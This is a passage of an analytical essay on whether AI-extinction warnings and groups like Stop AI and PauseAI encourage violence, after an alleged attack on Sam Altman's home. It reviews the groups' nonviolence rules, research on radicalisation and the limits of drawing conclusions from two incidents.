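Activists point first to their rules against violence, which both Stop AI and PauseAI have. The Future of Life Institute also condemned the attack on Altman's home. These statements matter because an angry newcomer who hears that everyone rejects violence has less reason to expect admiration for it. But Kirchner had publicly committed to nonviolence many times, so rules and promises can't guarantee what a desperate person will do.

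Activists also say that violence would fail. After Kirchner disappeared, John Sherman, who had interviewed him for the podcast, begged him not to hurt anyone because violence "would fail miserably, with terrible consequences for the movement". This seems right, since other engineers would replace anyone he killed, other companies would carry on, and legislators would become less willing to meet campaigners. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, similarly warns in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that violence can leave a whole movement feeling "tarnished".

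Research on whether violence backfires is mixed. In experiments by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, even violent radicals made moderate groups more popular, but those results are a poor guide to how the public would react to a real murder. Campaigners shouldn't rest the case against violence only on the prediction that it will backfire, because somebody might come to doubt that prediction, and killing people at an AI company would be wrong whether or not it backfired.

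The third reply is that people must be free to give a warning if it is true. A newspaper that exposes a corrupt mayor makes it slightly more likely that someone will attack him, but few people would want it to suppress the story. Altman suggested that a critical profile in *The New Yorker* might have played a part in the attack on his home. If a possible influence on one violent person were enough to condemn a publication, ordinary journalism would be condemned too.

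In the same blog post, Altman conceded that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", and he has warned of human extinction himself, so it would be odd to expect only his opponents to keep quiet about that risk.

Shapira debated the subject with Steven Balik, an investor and writer who had called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist" over his 2023 *Time* article about air strikes on rogue data centres. Shapira argued that Yudkowsky was describing how governments might enforce a treaty, not inviting readers to bomb anything. The distinction is important, and most people make a similar one about the police. They want the police to be able to use force, but don't conclude that they may use it themselves against anyone they consider dangerous. But no such treaty exists, and a reader who despairs of getting one may be tempted to ignore the distinction.

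Some activists think their groups make violence less likely. Valerie Sizemore of Stop AI told Goldman that peaceful organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, partly supports her. He pointed to the Luddites, English textile workers who turned to violence after people ignored their concerns about machinery, and said it would be wrong to blame such acts on the mere existence of campaign groups. Neither case fits Sizemore's idea very well, since Kirchner had helped to start a peaceful group and Moreno-Gama had found two, but nobody would hear about any people who gave up thoughts of violence because they joined a campaign.

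### What research on violence can show

Expecting the end of the world does not usually make people violent. Jehovah's Witnesses have preached for well over a century that it is near, and they refuse to fight in wars. But Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect that also expected an apocalypse, released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Catherine Wessinger, a scholar of religion, compared groups of this kind in *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (2000) and found that their beliefs alone didn't explain which of them became violent. Much depended on how a group and its opponents treated each other. Some groups turned violent when internal strain and outside opposition made them fear they would fail at their ultimate goal. That resembles what Hall said about Kirchner, who was exasperated by the movement's slow progress and had just lost an argument over its message. But Kirchner was one person,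 and his group responded to the crisis by expelling him and calling the police.

Research on political extremism likewise separates opinions from actions. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko emphasise that most people with radical opinions never act violently. This fits the gap Pho noticed between what AI safety advocates fear and what they are prepared to do, since most of them won't risk even a citation for trespassing.

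In *Bombing Alone* (2014), Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert studied 119 people in the United States and Europe who had carried out or planned terrorism alone or nearly alone. About a third had a history of mental illness. In 64% of cases, the offender had told family or friends about their intentions. That finding is useful for preventing attacks, but the study included only offenders, so it can't show whether a particular belief makes people more likely to become one.

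### Why two cases can't settle it

Two incidents are too few to reliably estimate how often such incidents should be expected. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number, given two observed, is about 0.2 to 7.2. Kirchner's case counts as an incident only under a broad definition, because no attack took place.

A larger problem is the lack of a comparison. Millions of people have heard that AI might kill everyone. To show that the warning increases violence, Weiss-Blatt would need to know how many of them became violent, and how many similar people would have done so without hearing it. If Moreno-Gama was psychotic, he might have fixed on a different enemy in another year. Extinction warnings could then have influenced whom he attacked without making him more likely to attack someone. That influence would still matter a great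 deal to Altman and his family, but it is different from radicalisation.

Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026) describes an attack in the same month that had no known connection to fears of extinction. Someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman and left a note that read "no data centers". People who object to data centres over noise, water or electricity bills are no more to blame for that shooting than PauseAI is for the petrol bomb.

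Kirchner's case is also ambiguous about the effect of gloomy messages. Hall said that he and others wanted to move away from them, and he thought this had made Kirchner feel "betrayed and scared". Years of frightening talk may have worn Kirchner down, but if Hall is right, the attempt to soften it may also have contributed to the final quarrel.

### Rules and responses

After Kirchner's expulsion, Hall said that Stop AI would offer a more hopeful message "rather than just trying to scare people, even if the truth is scary". He suggested holding a global general strike before AI took so many jobs that workers lost their leverage. The mentoring by members of Extinction Rebellion also responds to the strain that Kirchner's friends described. By April 2026 the group was promising nonviolence "in both actions and statements". It also said it had "always adhered to nonviolent activism". That is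 true of its protests, as far as anyone knows, but it is hard to say the same of all its founders' statements, given Reichstadter's remark about bullets.

PauseAI US already had much stricter rules, which it described in its statement on the lockdown. Its volunteers must sign an agreement to avoid violence and obey the law. Organisers check signs at protests and reject any with words or images, such as blood, that someone could take as a hint of violence.

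| | Stop AI | PauseAI and PauseAI US |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking doors | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Violence against people | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Damage to property | Not stated | Counts as violence |
| Talk of violence | No jokes about it; leads to a ban from the forum | No jokes about it, and no figurative language that could sound like a threat |
| Checks | Not stated | Signed agreement; vetted signs; a volunteer keeps the pavement clear |

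Most of these rules seem to predate the attack on Altman's home, and some predate Kirchner's disappearance. The clearest changes were in Stop AI's leadership and tone, but its first statement about Kirchner still ended, "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum called this inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people had reason to fear for their safety. The ending was probably meant as a jab at PauseAI, but frightened employees could easily have read it as defiance.

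Sherman removed the podcast interview with Kirchner and a documentary he had made with Stop AI, though Weiss-Blatt kept copies. Removing them may keep a few people from imitating Kirchner, but also makes it harder for outsiders to check what the activists said.

Discord banned Moreno-Gama for what he allegedly did outside the platform. Altman published a photograph of his husband and son, hoping to discourage further attacks. In SFist's *Young Man Who Came From Texas to Allegedly Kill Sam Altman* (2026), Altman says that much criticism of the industry comes from sincere concern, and asks everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". This was a generous response from a man whose home had just been attacked, but it would be unfair to apply the request about tactics equally to a petrol bomb and a sit-in.

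The groups could learn most from Moreno-Gama's question about whether he would be banned for talking about violence. Stop AI answered firmly, which enforced its rule and kept the subject off its forum. But people who plan violence alone often tell somebody first, and a ban on the subject gives them a reason not to. A moderator could enforce the same rule and also message the person privately, ask why they wanted to know, and call for help if the answer was alarming.
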